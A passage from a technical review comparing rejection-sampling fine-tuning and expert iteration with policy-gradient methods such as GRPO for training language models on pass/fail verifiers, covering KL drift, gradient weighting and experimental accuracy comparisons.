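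Developers therefore have to measure how far RFT has moved a model on the trained network itself. The bound log(1/p) still holds for users who sample until an answer passes, because they return the passing answer itself.

### Training on best-of-n winners

Developers can also train a network on the winners of best-of-n, so that a single answer from it resembles the best of n from the reference model. If they keep the winner even when it fails, the target is the best-of-n distribution. On any one prompt, this distribution is the KL-regularised optimum for some β, so maximum likelihood on the unweighted winners aims at that optimum.

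If developers discard the winners that fail, the target is again the filtered model. The procedure is then RFT capped at one answer per prompt, with each prompt weighted in proportion to 1 − (1−p)^n instead of p.

Several methods aim at the best-of-n distribution in more elaborate ways. BOND, by Sessa and colleagues, minimises a mixture of the forward and reverse KL. Minimising the forward part amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* notes for an objective of this kind. Variational best-of-n, by Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), uses the reverse KL alone. The reverse KL is usable here because the best-of-n distribution, unlike the filtered model, gives failing answers a positive probability, which keeps the divergence finite.

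BoNBoN (Gui et al., 2024) combines fine-tuning on the winners with a second loss that contrasts the best and worst answers in each batch. These methods were mainly meant for graded rewards, where increasing n keeps moving the target towards better answers. With a pass/fail verifier, increasing n can move the target only as far as the filtered model, and BoNBoN's contrast is informative only in batches that contain both a pass and a failure. In the running example, 57% of batches of eight contain both.

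## What does repeating the procedure do, and how does it differ from a policy gradient?

If a model learned every round perfectly, a single stronger round could achieve the same result as repeating the procedure. Repetition helps in practice because models learn each round imperfectly, from a limited number of samples, and because training on one prompt can improve their answers to another. A policy-gradient method such as GRPO draws new answers after one or a few training steps instead of after a full round of fine-tuning. On a fresh batch of answers, its average update differs from that of fine-tuning on the passing answers only in how much weight each prompt gets. The methods differ more once they reuse a batch.

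### Rounds learned perfectly

One perfect round of RFT produces the filtered model, whose answers always pass. Filtering them again removes nothing, so later rounds leave the model unchanged.

Best-of-n takes longer to reach the same end point. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of n answers from a best-of-n model is the same as taking the best of n² answers from the original. After K perfect rounds, the model therefore matches best-of-n^K, and its pass rate is 1 − (1−p)^(n^K). For a prompt with p = 0.01 and n = 4:

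| Round | Equivalent to | Pass rate | KL from the previous round's model | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 15% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 47% | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 92% | 0.47 | 3.98 |

The divergence from the reference model stays below log(1/p), which is 4.61 nats here. It is much larger than the sum of the divergences at the four steps, 0.89 nats, because KL divergences do not add up across steps. Developers who compare each model only with its predecessor can therefore badly underestimate the total drift.

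Four rounds of four draws use 16 samples per prompt, while best-of-256 uses 256. To get this saving, Sessa and colleagues fix a small n, such as 2, and repeatedly train the model towards the best-of-n version of a recent copy of itself. But the saving depends on how well the model generalises. At p = 0.01, four draws contain no pass 96% of the time, so the samples for that prompt usually contain nothing to learn from.

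KL-regularised updates accumulate similarly. Each exact update multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If the updated model becomes the new reference, the next update multiplies the odds by the same factor, so K rounds at β equal one round at β/K. Shu and colleagues prove this for repeated weighted fine-tuning, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the same result for a reinforcement-learning method that periodically refreshes its reference.

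In the running example, where p = 0.1, an update at β = 0.455 multiplies the odds of passing by nine. Over three rounds, the pass rate rises to 50%, then 90%, then 98.8%, and the KL divergence from the original model rises to 0.51, 1.76 and 2.21 nats. A KL penalty against a moving reference therefore limits how much the model drifts in each round, but doesn't limit its total drift from the original model.

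In all these cases, perfect rounds on a single prompt only move the model towards the filtered model, along the curve that gives the highest pass rate for each value of KL.

### What real rounds add

After a round of RFT, some of the network's answers usually still fail, so filtering its new answers gives it more to learn. The new samples also contain more passes, which matters most on hard prompts.

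Shu and colleagues compare two ways of using a fixed number of draws. For a prompt with a 1% pass rate, 100 draws from the reference model alone give a 63% chance of at least one pass. If the developer instead draws 25 answers in each of four rounds, with an exact update at β = 0.455 after each, at least one pass is almost certain. The pass rate rises from 1% in the first round to 8%, 45% and 88% in the next three.

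This comparison assumes that the model makes the exact update after every round, even if the batch contained no pass. The first 25 draws contain no pass 78% of the time. A model that learned each prompt separately would then stay at a 1% pass rate until its first pass. Its chance of finding a pass within 100 draws would be 63%, the same as if it were never updated. Repetition therefore helps the model find its first pass on a hard prompt only if training on other prompts raises the pass rate on that one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) similarly notes that no method in this family can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

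Fitting errors accumulate over the rounds. Shu and colleagues bound their effect for repeated updates at a fixed β. Averaged over the K models that supply the samples, the pass rate falls short of 100% by at most

β·log(1/p)/K + 1/(8β) + β·ε

where ε is the average fitting error per round, measured as the increase in forward KL from the filtered model compared with an exact update. In the running example with β = 1 and ten rounds, the first two terms come to 0.36, and the true average shortfall with exact updates is 0.28. An average error of 0.1 nats per round adds at most 0.1 to the bound. The errors add up over the rounds but do not multiply.

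Some errors are permanent, though. Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions, one nine times as common as the other, and the model memorises ten passes in each round. The ten passes in a round have a 35% chance of omitting the rarer solution. If they do, the model stops producing it, and no later round can bring it back.

### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, by alternating between inferring the hidden part and refitting the model. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) describes expert iteration as EM and calls its version ReST-EM. Here the hidden part is the answer, and all that is observed is that it passed.

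For a model π_θ with pass rate μ_θ, and any distribution q over passing answers,

log μ_θ = −KL(q‖π_θ) + KL(q‖π_θ conditioned on passing)

Each round has two steps:

1. Sample and filter. This sets q to the current model conditioned on passing, which makes the last term zero.
2. Fine-tune on the passes. This reduces KL(q‖π_θ), so the first term on the right rises. The last term cannot fall below zero, so log μ_θ rises by at least as much.

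The pass rate on a single prompt therefore never falls if the training loss falls. For several prompts, the guarantee depends on how much weight each one gets. If every prompt has equal weight, the average of log μ_θ never falls. If every passing answer has equal weight, as in the objective of Singh and colleagues, a prompt counts in proportion to its old pass rate, and the guarantee becomes

Σ μ_old · log( μ_new/μ_old ) ≥ 0

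where the sum is over prompts. Since log z ≤ z − 1, the left side is at most Σ (μ_new − μ_old), so the average pass rate never falls. Both guarantees assume enough samples to represent q accurately, and they apply only to the training prompts.

Shenfeld and colleagues make a stronger claim in the appendix to *RL's Razor*. They describe policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward as the same alternation, and argue that it converges to the closest policy to the starting model, in KL(π‖π_ref), among the policies that always pass and that the network can represent. Their proof has three conditions:

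- The policies form an exponential family (a class whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising constant) and give every answer a positive probability.
- At least one of these policies always passes.
- Each refit is exact, or the fitting errors over all rounds have a finite sum.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the first condition. The first two conditions also contradict each other on any task the model can fail, because a policy that gives every answer a positive probability sometimes fails. The obvious fix is to include policies that the family can approach but not reach.

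Even then, exact rounds can converge to the wrong policy. Suppose a model writes two-letter answers, picking each letter independently with probabilities 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. The verifier passes AA, BB, BC and CB. Among models that pick letters independently and always pass, the closest to the starting model always writes AA, at a KL divergence of log(1/0.16) = 1.83 nats. Repeated filtering and refitting instead converges to always writing BB, at 3.22 nats. B becomes more likely in each round because it can pass alongside either B or C, while A passes only alongside another A.

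Policy gradients can also miss the closest policy even when the model can represent every distribution. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, and one wrong answer. Each answer has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A perfect round of RFT keeps the ratio of the correct answers' probabilities at 9 to 1. Gradient ascent on the pass rate raises the score of the more common correct answer faster, and by the time the model passes 99% of the time, the ratio is about 240 to 1. The third condition fails here because the failure rate falls so slowly that the fitting errors add up to infinity.

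The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of why training on the model's own samples tends to keep the model close to its starting point, not as a guarantee that training finds the closest solution.

### Restarting from the base model or continuing

In each round, developers can train either the original model or the latest one on the new data. Like Zelikman and colleagues in STaR, Singh and colleagues restart from the original. They report that restarting worked about as well on the training task as continuing from the latest model, and much better on other tasks.

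The target is the same whether each round fine-tunes the original model or the latest one, because it depends only on which model supplied the samples. With unlimited data and training, a model flexible enough to match the target would reach it from either starting point. In practice, training stops early, and a model restarted from the original keeps more of the original's behaviour on inputs the new data do not cover. It also learns from one dataset instead of accumulating the effects of several.

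The EM guarantee is easier to satisfy when training continues from the latest model, because any reduction in the loss is then enough. A restarted model must first bring its loss down to the latest model's, so a short training run can lower the pass rate.

Developers can also choose how often to draw new samples from the current model. Singh and colleagues do this after training on the whole dataset, whereas an older method, iterative maximum likelihood, does it for every small batch of prompts. With only one gradient step per batch, iterative maximum likelihood becomes a policy-gradient method.

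### Gradients at the current policy

Suppose a developer draws N answers to a prompt from the current model and takes one gradient step. Until the end of the discussion of failed answers, p is the current model's pass rate. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to change the weights to make answer y more probable.

**Equal weight per passing answer.** The developer adds up ∇log π(y) over the passes and divides by N. The average result is

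Σ π(y)·v(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ v(y)·∇π(y) = ∇p

This is exactly the gradient of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with a reward of 0 or 1. Plain RFT and REINFORCE are therefore the same algorithm for a single step on fresh samples.

**Equal weight per prompt.** Here the developer divides by the number of passes instead of N, and skips the prompt if there are none. Each pass is a sample from the current model conditioned on passing, for which the average of ∇log π(y) is ∇log p, or ∇p/p. The batch contains a pass with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, so the average gradient is

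[ 1 − (1−p)^N ]/p · ∇p

The weight is the same factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of a passing answer. As N grows, the weight approaches 1/p and the gradient approaches ∇log p. Davis and Recht show that drawing answers until a fixed number pass gives ∇log p exactly.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method, MaxRL, on this estimator. For any N, it climbs the objective

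pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N

With N = 1, the objective is the ordinary pass rate p, and as N grows it approaches log p plus a constant. Extra samples therefore change what the method optimises, while in REINFORCE they only reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Davis and Recht had derived the same function in a different form a few months earlier.

**GRPO.** Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1−p)), gives an average gradient of ∇p/√(p(1−p)) when groups are large. Davis and Recht identify the corresponding objective as 2·arcsin(√p). For a finite group in which a fraction f passes, the average weight on ∇p is

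E[ √(f(1−f)) ] / ( p(1−p) )

This is much lower on hard prompts, because most groups contain no pass and give no signal.

| Pass rate p | Equal weight per passing answer | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Equal weight per prompt, 8 draws | Equal weight per prompt, unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
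| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale. In the large-group formula, GRPO gives a prompt with p = 0.01 five times the weight of one with p = 0.5. With groups of eight, the ratio is only 1.4. GRPO is also the only one of these methods that gives more weight to prompts the model nearly always solves than to those it solves half the time.

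GRPO replaces the reward with an advantage by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient direction unchanged, but the division changes the relative weights of the prompts and so the direction of the combined gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues' remark that using an advantage leaves the expected direction unchanged is therefore true only of the subtraction.

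### Does the weighting matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. With a single prompt, the objectives all have the same solutions. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, they all reach their maximum when the model always passes. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

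Tajwar and colleagues argue that log p is the principled choice, because supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the correct label. Davis and Recht had already questioned this analogy. If a prompt has many correct answers, maximising the log of their combined probability is not ordinary maximum likelihood.

The stronger argument for log p is that it raises low pass rates faster. Consider a prompt whose odds of passing are e^θ, with θ the only trainable parameter, and train it by gradient ascent with very small steps. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% takes about 108 units of training time with the objective p, about 20 with GRPO's large-group objective, and about 5.6 with log p. The gradient of p is tiny when the model rarely passes, and the gradient of log p compensates by dividing it by p. A higher learning rate would have the same effect on one prompt, but prompts trained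 together share a learning rate.

An experiment by Tajwar and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained an image classifier from scratch on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the correct label, a task where they could also calculate the gradient of log p exactly. REINFORCE started with a low pass rate and made little progress, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL improved with more samples and closely followed exact maximum likelihood. So the choice of objective can determine whether a model learns at all in a realistic amount of training, even if the objectives have the same ideal end point.

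*RL2ML* (2026) develops a range of objectives between p and log p, each with an estimator that matches it exactly for a finite number of samples.

### What failed answers add

RFT ignores failed answers, while GRPO lowers their probability. On fresh samples, this makes less difference than it seems to. The average of ∇log π(y) over all of a model's answers is

Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

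A developer can therefore subtract any constant b, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the average gradient. With b = p, passing answers get a weight of 1 − p and failing ones get −p. Raising the probability of passing answers and lowering that of failing ones are two ways of estimating the same gradient direction, because the probabilities add up to one.

The baseline can reduce noise in the gradient estimate. If passing and failing answers have gradients of similar size and the average gradient is small compared with the noise, the variance is proportional to p without a baseline and to p(1−p) with one. The baseline therefore cuts the variance by 1% at p = 0.01 and by 90% at p = 0.9, so failed answers help most on easy prompts, where they are rare. GRPO likewise gives each failing answer nine times the weight of a passing one at p = 0.9, and the ratio is reversed at p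 = 0.1.

Subtracting p does not always lower the variance. In the one-parameter example above, it increases the variance 64-fold at a pass rate of 0.9, because the rare failures have much larger gradients than the passes. Tajwar and colleagues found that a baseline generally reduced the variance in their experiments, especially with few samples per prompt. Their version also skips prompts without a pass, which changes the objective very slightly. With N samples, the sum of pass@k/k stops at N − 1 instead of N.

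The equivalence ends when developers reuse a batch. After the first step, the answers come from an old policy, π_old, and the average of ∇log π_θ(y) over them is no longer zero. Suppose that training continues on the same answers with weights v − p, where p is the pass rate of π_old. Apart from a constant, the objective is then

p · [ KL(π_old‖π_θ) − KL(π₊‖π_θ) ]

where π₊ is the old policy conditioned on passing. The second term is the goal of RFT. The first rewards the model for moving away from the old policy, and it can grow without limit as the failed answers become less and less probable. RFT has no such term, so reusing its data risks overfitting but not this runaway effect.

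GRPO therefore needs a correction for old samples. It multiplies each weight by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, so the push against a failed answer fades as that answer becomes rarer. It also clips the ratio, which stops the push toward a passing answer once the ratio rises above an upper limit and the push against a failed answer once the ratio falls below a lower limit.

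The ratio for a whole answer would give the correct average gradient, but it is very noisy for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the ratio for the answer is about 21,000. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token instead. This avoids multiplying the ratios together but generally biases the gradient, as Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) explain in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*. They add that samples can be out of date even if nobody deliberately reuses them, because large systems generate answers and update the model at the same time, often with slightly different software for each.

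### How GRPO's pass rate evolves

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what GRPO would do if each round solved its optimisation problem exactly. The analysis leaves out clipping and keeps a KL penalty against the original reference model. In each round, GRPO standardises the rewards using the pass rate of the previous round, p_k. The gap between the standardised rewards for a pass and a failure is 1/√(p_k(1−p_k)), so the new odds of passing are

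p_(k+1)/(1−p_(k+1)) = p/(1−p) · exp( 1/( β·√( p_k(1−p_k) + ε ) ) )

where p is again the reference model's pass rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Each round therefore produces the KL-regularised optimum for a smaller penalty, which is β·√(p_k(1−p_k)) if ε is negligible. The square root is at most one half, so standardising the rewards at least halves the effective β. Exact GRPO also stays on the optimal curve of pass rate against KL for each prompt, and its KL divergence never exceeds log(1/p).

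If the pass rate converges, it converges to a fixed point, a value that the formula maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above the reference model's pass rate. In the running example with β = 1, the pass rate goes from 10% to 76%, then 53%, then about 45%, where it stays. The ordinary optimum for β = 1 passes 23% of the time.

The pass rate doesn't always settle. Mroueh shows that it converges from nearby starting points if β is greater than

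|2p* − 1| / ( 2·√( p*(1−p*) ) )

where p* is the fixed point and ε is again negligible. One of Mroueh's examples has p = 0.001 and β = 5. Its fixed point is about 0.9%, which would require β of at least 5.3, and the pass rate jumps from 0.1% to 35%, back to 0.15% and then up to 14%. A low pass rate makes the standardised reward for a pass very large, which causes an overshoot, and the next round's smaller standardised reward lets the KL penalty pull the model back.

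A prompt can also have several fixed points, and a pass rate of 100% is nearly always one of them. Oddly, at β = 1, a prompt that starts at 10% is predicted to settle at 45%, while one that starts at 1% is predicted to jump to 99.6% in the first round and then approach 100%. Real training is unlikely to behave this way, because it takes small, clipped steps, and a group of 16 answers to the harder prompt contains no pass 85% of the time.

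Mroueh compared the theory with a training run, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K at β = 0.1. Average accuracy on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some questions quickly reached a pass rate of 100%, some oscillated, and those the model had never solved hardly changed. But at this β the formula predicts almost 100% for every question with a measurable initial pass rate. The gap between the measured pass rates and the predicted fixed points narrowed during training and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. Another likely reason is that the formula describes prompts the model trains on, whereas these were test questions, on which any improvement had to come from generalisation.

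## Which gives higher accuracy in experiments?

Reinforcement learning usually reaches higher accuracy than fine-tuning on passing answers, but its lead ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the study and on how accuracy is measured. The lead tends to be small when the current model generates the passing answers and the training set is large. In a controlled study where the starting model generated the answers and the training set had at most 100 prompts, the lead was eight to eleven points on the main measure. Fine-tuning on passing answers was more accurate in a few comparisons. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with known answers.

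### A controlled comparison on a counting task

In October 2026, Chaudhry published the most direct comparison of RFT with GRPO. Each problem in the comparison asks for a single integer, such as a count or a median, computed from a range of integers after a few filters and transformations (for example, keeping the even numbers and squaring each one). Chaudhry used both methods to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Both methods had the same prompts, verifier and limit of 4,352 tokens per answer.

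There were three sets of training prompts:

- The easy set had 100 prompts that the starting model passed at least six times in eight.
- The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard prompts, where hard means at most one pass in eight.
- The curated set had the 73 mixed prompts that the starting model passed between one and seven times in eight.

GRPO had 19,200 samples on each of the three sets. RFT had the same number on the easy and mixed sets but 14,016 on the curated set, and it drew all its samples from the starting model before training. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each set, 27 runs in all, but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO, without any search. Each final figure is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

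| Training prompts | RFT accuracy (%) | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The starting model scored 67.3% on the same 300 test problems, so RFT barely changed its accuracy. These scores use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. With random sampling, the starting model scored only 42.5%, the RFT models 51% to 54% and the GRPO models 70% to 77%. GRPO's lead over RFT was then 17 to 25 points, more than double its lead with greedy decoding. The pass rate in the theory corresponds to the accuracy with random sampling.

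GRPO improved accuracy most on hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. On easy problems, where the starting model already scored 92%, all the trained models scored between 92% and 97%.

RFT's training data probably explains part of this difference. Hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 7.5% (595 of 7,961) of the passing answers that RFT trained on. GRPO drew eight answers each time it visited a prompt, regardless of difficulty. Capping the number of answers kept per prompt might have helped RFT, but Chaudhry did not test this.

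GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all pass or all fail, so its advantage might come mostly from ignoring uninformative prompts. Chaudhry tested this with a curated set that removed such prompts in advance, and predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the full mixed set. The filter did little to reduce the imbalance, since at most 595 of the 6,653 answers in the curated data came from hard prompts.

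Iterated RFT, with each round sampling from the latest model, reached 70.1% after three rounds on the curated prompts. This is 3.2 points above single-round RFT and 7.7 below GRPO. The gain over single-round RFT may not be entirely due to fresher samples, because the iterated version also trained on more answers and took more optimiser steps. The gain is also not much larger than the 2.3 points by which accuracy could change when the same model was tested on a different machine.

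Two control runs used the GRPO recipe with rewards that ignore correctness. Random rewards lowered greedy accuracy to 47.7%. Rewarding any final answer in an accepted format gave 63.7%, while the correctness reward gave 78.7% with the same seed. GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy therefore depended on learning which answers were correct. RFT's gain in sampled accuracy did not clearly depend on this, because the format reward raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, higher than any RFT model.

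Truncated answers complicate the results, because the GRPO models wrote longer answers and an answer that reached the token limit counted as wrong. On the main test, GRPO would still lead by at least six points if every truncated RFT answer were correct and every truncated GRPO answer wrong. On a harder test, with larger ranges and more steps, the GRPO models scored 31% to 34% and the RFT models 26% to 29%, but the limit cut off between a quarter and a half of GRPO's answers. Chaudhry later doubled the limit at test time for the curated models, and GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

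Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training, but added the easy and mixed comparisons after seeing the test results. Only the later two use equal numbers of samples. The same method led on all three sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the study covers only one task and one starting model.

### Filtered training with fresh samples

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They tested RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of expert iteration that draws new answers after every few gradient steps. Each round used 1,024 problems from a training set of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. They tuned every method and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per question.

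| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. RAFT++, which adds the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses to correct for slightly outdated samples, achieved 99% and 95%. Adding the ratios without clipping made RAFT worse.

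The close results make sense because one step of plain RFT on fresh samples is the same as REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same connection for RAFT. The REINFORCE run in the table instead gives failing answers a reward of −1.

Which method is more accurate also depends on how long training runs. RAFT++, a form of filtered training, improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which left the model fewer new solutions to find.

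They also asked why GRPO beat REINFORCE, and concluded that prompts whose answers all fail hurt REINFORCE. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE pushes down every answer to such a prompt without showing the model a better one, while GRPO gives the prompt zero weight. Removing these prompts from REINFORCE raised the training reward considerably. However, subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives these prompts zero weight, and that change did not raise the reward, so their explanation is incomplete.

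Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO with a pass/fail verifier is essentially a form of filtered fine-tuning. They compared it with two simpler methods that also sample from the current model. One only raises the probability of passing answers. The other also lowers the probability of failing answers, weighting the two groups equally. They tested the methods on GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

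| Model and task | Passes only (%) | Passes and failures (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 56.9 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

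The method that usually comes closest to GRPO in accuracy also trains on failures and uses the same ratios and clipping, so it is nearly the same method. The results suggest that GRPO's exact weights often matter little. Fine-tuning on passes alone trailed GRPO on GSM8K for all four models and by 18 points in one Countdown test, so the results don't show that it is equivalent to GRPO.

GSM8K may also be a poor test of these methods, because much of the improvement on it could come from learning to present an answer properly. One starting model, with 7 billion parameters and already tuned for mathematics, scored 0.07% before training, which probably reflects the format of its answers more than its arithmetic. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B only to avoid failing answers raised its GSM8K score from 23% to 76%, about as high as any other method, but the same procedure led to a score of zero on Countdown.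 In Chaudhry's experiment, the model trained on the format reward scored 93.2% on GSM8K, level with the GRPO models.

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about learning from passes alone. *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (Xu and Fang, 2026) introduces POPO, which trains on the current model's passing answers and penalises changes in the model's internal representations. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model scored 36.67% on the AIME 2025 competition with POPO and 30.00% with GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30.

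In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) concluded that negative feedback is essential. They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems and averaged accuracy over five English mathematics benchmarks. On two of the models, RAFT scored just over a point lower than GRPO (36.0% against 37.3%, and 19.0% against 20.1%). On Qwen2.5-0.5B, RAFT lowered accuracy from the starting model's 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%.

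The lack of negative feedback probably isn't the whole reason for this collapse. Carrino and colleagues also ran REINFORCE without negative rewards, so it did not directly lower the probability of any answer, and it still scored 22.6%. Their version of RAFT keeps the highest-ranked answer to every prompt, so when all eight answers are wrong, it trains on a wrong one. This could have contributed to the collapse, although Llama-3.2-1B, which started from lower scores, did not collapse.

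### A case where policy gradients made the model worse

In *HexIt*, Narayanan and Persson (2026) report the clearest success for expert iteration, although their model doesn't write text but cuts solid shapes into six-sided blocks for engineering simulations. A typical solved test shape takes 153 decisions, a program checks only the final result, and random choices never succeed. They first trained a small network to copy constructed solutions, then improved it with up to five rounds of expert iteration on 12,000 shapes.

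Expert iteration helped most on large shapes with cut-off edges and corners. The success rate for a single attempt rose from about 3% to 6%, and the share of shapes solved at least once in 20 attempts rose from 20% to 36%. Training for just as long on only the first round's solutions produced almost no improvement on validation shapes, which suggests that the gain came from the new solutions, although the difference between the two runs was not quite statistically significant.

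They then tried other update methods on 64 shapes, starting each method from the same copied policy. Each ran for three rounds, with 1,024 sampled attempts and up to 1,000 optimiser steps per round. PPO, GRPO and a PPO variant called VinePPO all lowered the success rate, even on the training shapes. POPO raised the single-attempt success rate on the training shapes by 7.4 points, but lowered the share of validation shapes solved within 20 attempts by 3.9 points. A version of POPO that weighted all successful attempts equally left performance roughly unchanged.

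This is weaker evidence against GRPO than it first appears. The small test did not include full expert iteration, and Narayanan and Persson did not tune the policy-gradient methods for that test. The runs with a limit on KL divergence exceeded it within 20 steps, so the steps were probably too large for these methods. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO took only one step on each batch of samples. The HexIt result does show that a stable imitation method can be better when successes are rare and nobody has found good settings for reinforcement learning.

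### Earlier comparisons

Earlier comparisons also gave mixed results. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama 2 models. After initial training on supplied solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48% on GSM8K with expert iteration and 44% with PPO. Without that initial training, PPO scored one point higher. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, expert iteration scored 14 points higher.

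In the same year, *DeepSeekMath* reported that RFT with fresh samples beat RFT with samples drawn once, and that GRPO beat both. However, GRPO's answers were graded by a trained reward model, while RFT used a simple check of the final result, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. Singh and colleagues compared ReST-EM, their 2023 version of expert iteration, with fine-tuning on human-written solutions, not with reinforcement learning.

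### Why the results differ

Accuracy seems to depend heavily on whether the training answers come from the starting model or the current one. RAFT draws new answers in every round, while Chaudhry's RFT drew them once. Zhang and Zhang found that GRPO's accuracy also declined with older samples, as they increased the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model from 8 to 128.

Sampling answers only once can still work well when there are many prompts. Shu and colleagues sampled answers once for thousands of questions, and their RFT model scored within one point of GRPO on GSM8K and within three points on MATH. With only 100 prompts, training on the same answers for several passes may do little to improve the model on new problems. The number of prompts could therefore explain as much of the disagreement as the age of the samples, but none of these studies varied both.

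The effect of training on failing answers is easier to estimate. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, adding failing answers to otherwise similar training raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 points. On Countdown, it raised accuracy by 12 points for one model and lowered it by 6 and 2 points for two others. Carrino and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that ignores every answer with a below-average reward. This lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on their smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but by only 1.6 and 0.3 points on the others.

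Failing answers should matter least on hard prompts. In large groups of fresh samples, passing and failing answers contribute to GRPO's average gradient in the same direction, in the ratio 1−p to p, where p is the current pass rate. Dropping the failing answers therefore removes 1% of the gradient on a prompt that passes 1% of the time and 90% on one that passes 90% of the time. So failing answers alone are unlikely to explain GRPO's large lead on Chaudhry's hard problems, although they could affect noise and variety.

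The weight each prompt receives is a more likely cause. RFT without a cap gives easy prompts most of the weight, which should do more harm when difficulty varies widely. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* offers related evidence from mazes and GSM8K. Its method gives hard prompts more weight than GRPO does, and during training it produced at least one correct answer on a larger share of prompts.

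Tuning also differs between the studies. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, Chaudhry tuned only RFT, and HexIt's policy-gradient runs used settings from an earlier pilot. Chaudhry chose among RFT settings using 100 validation problems, where each score has a standard error of almost five points. The candidates scored between 57% and 67%, so chance probably influenced some of the choices, and the chosen settings may not be good ones.

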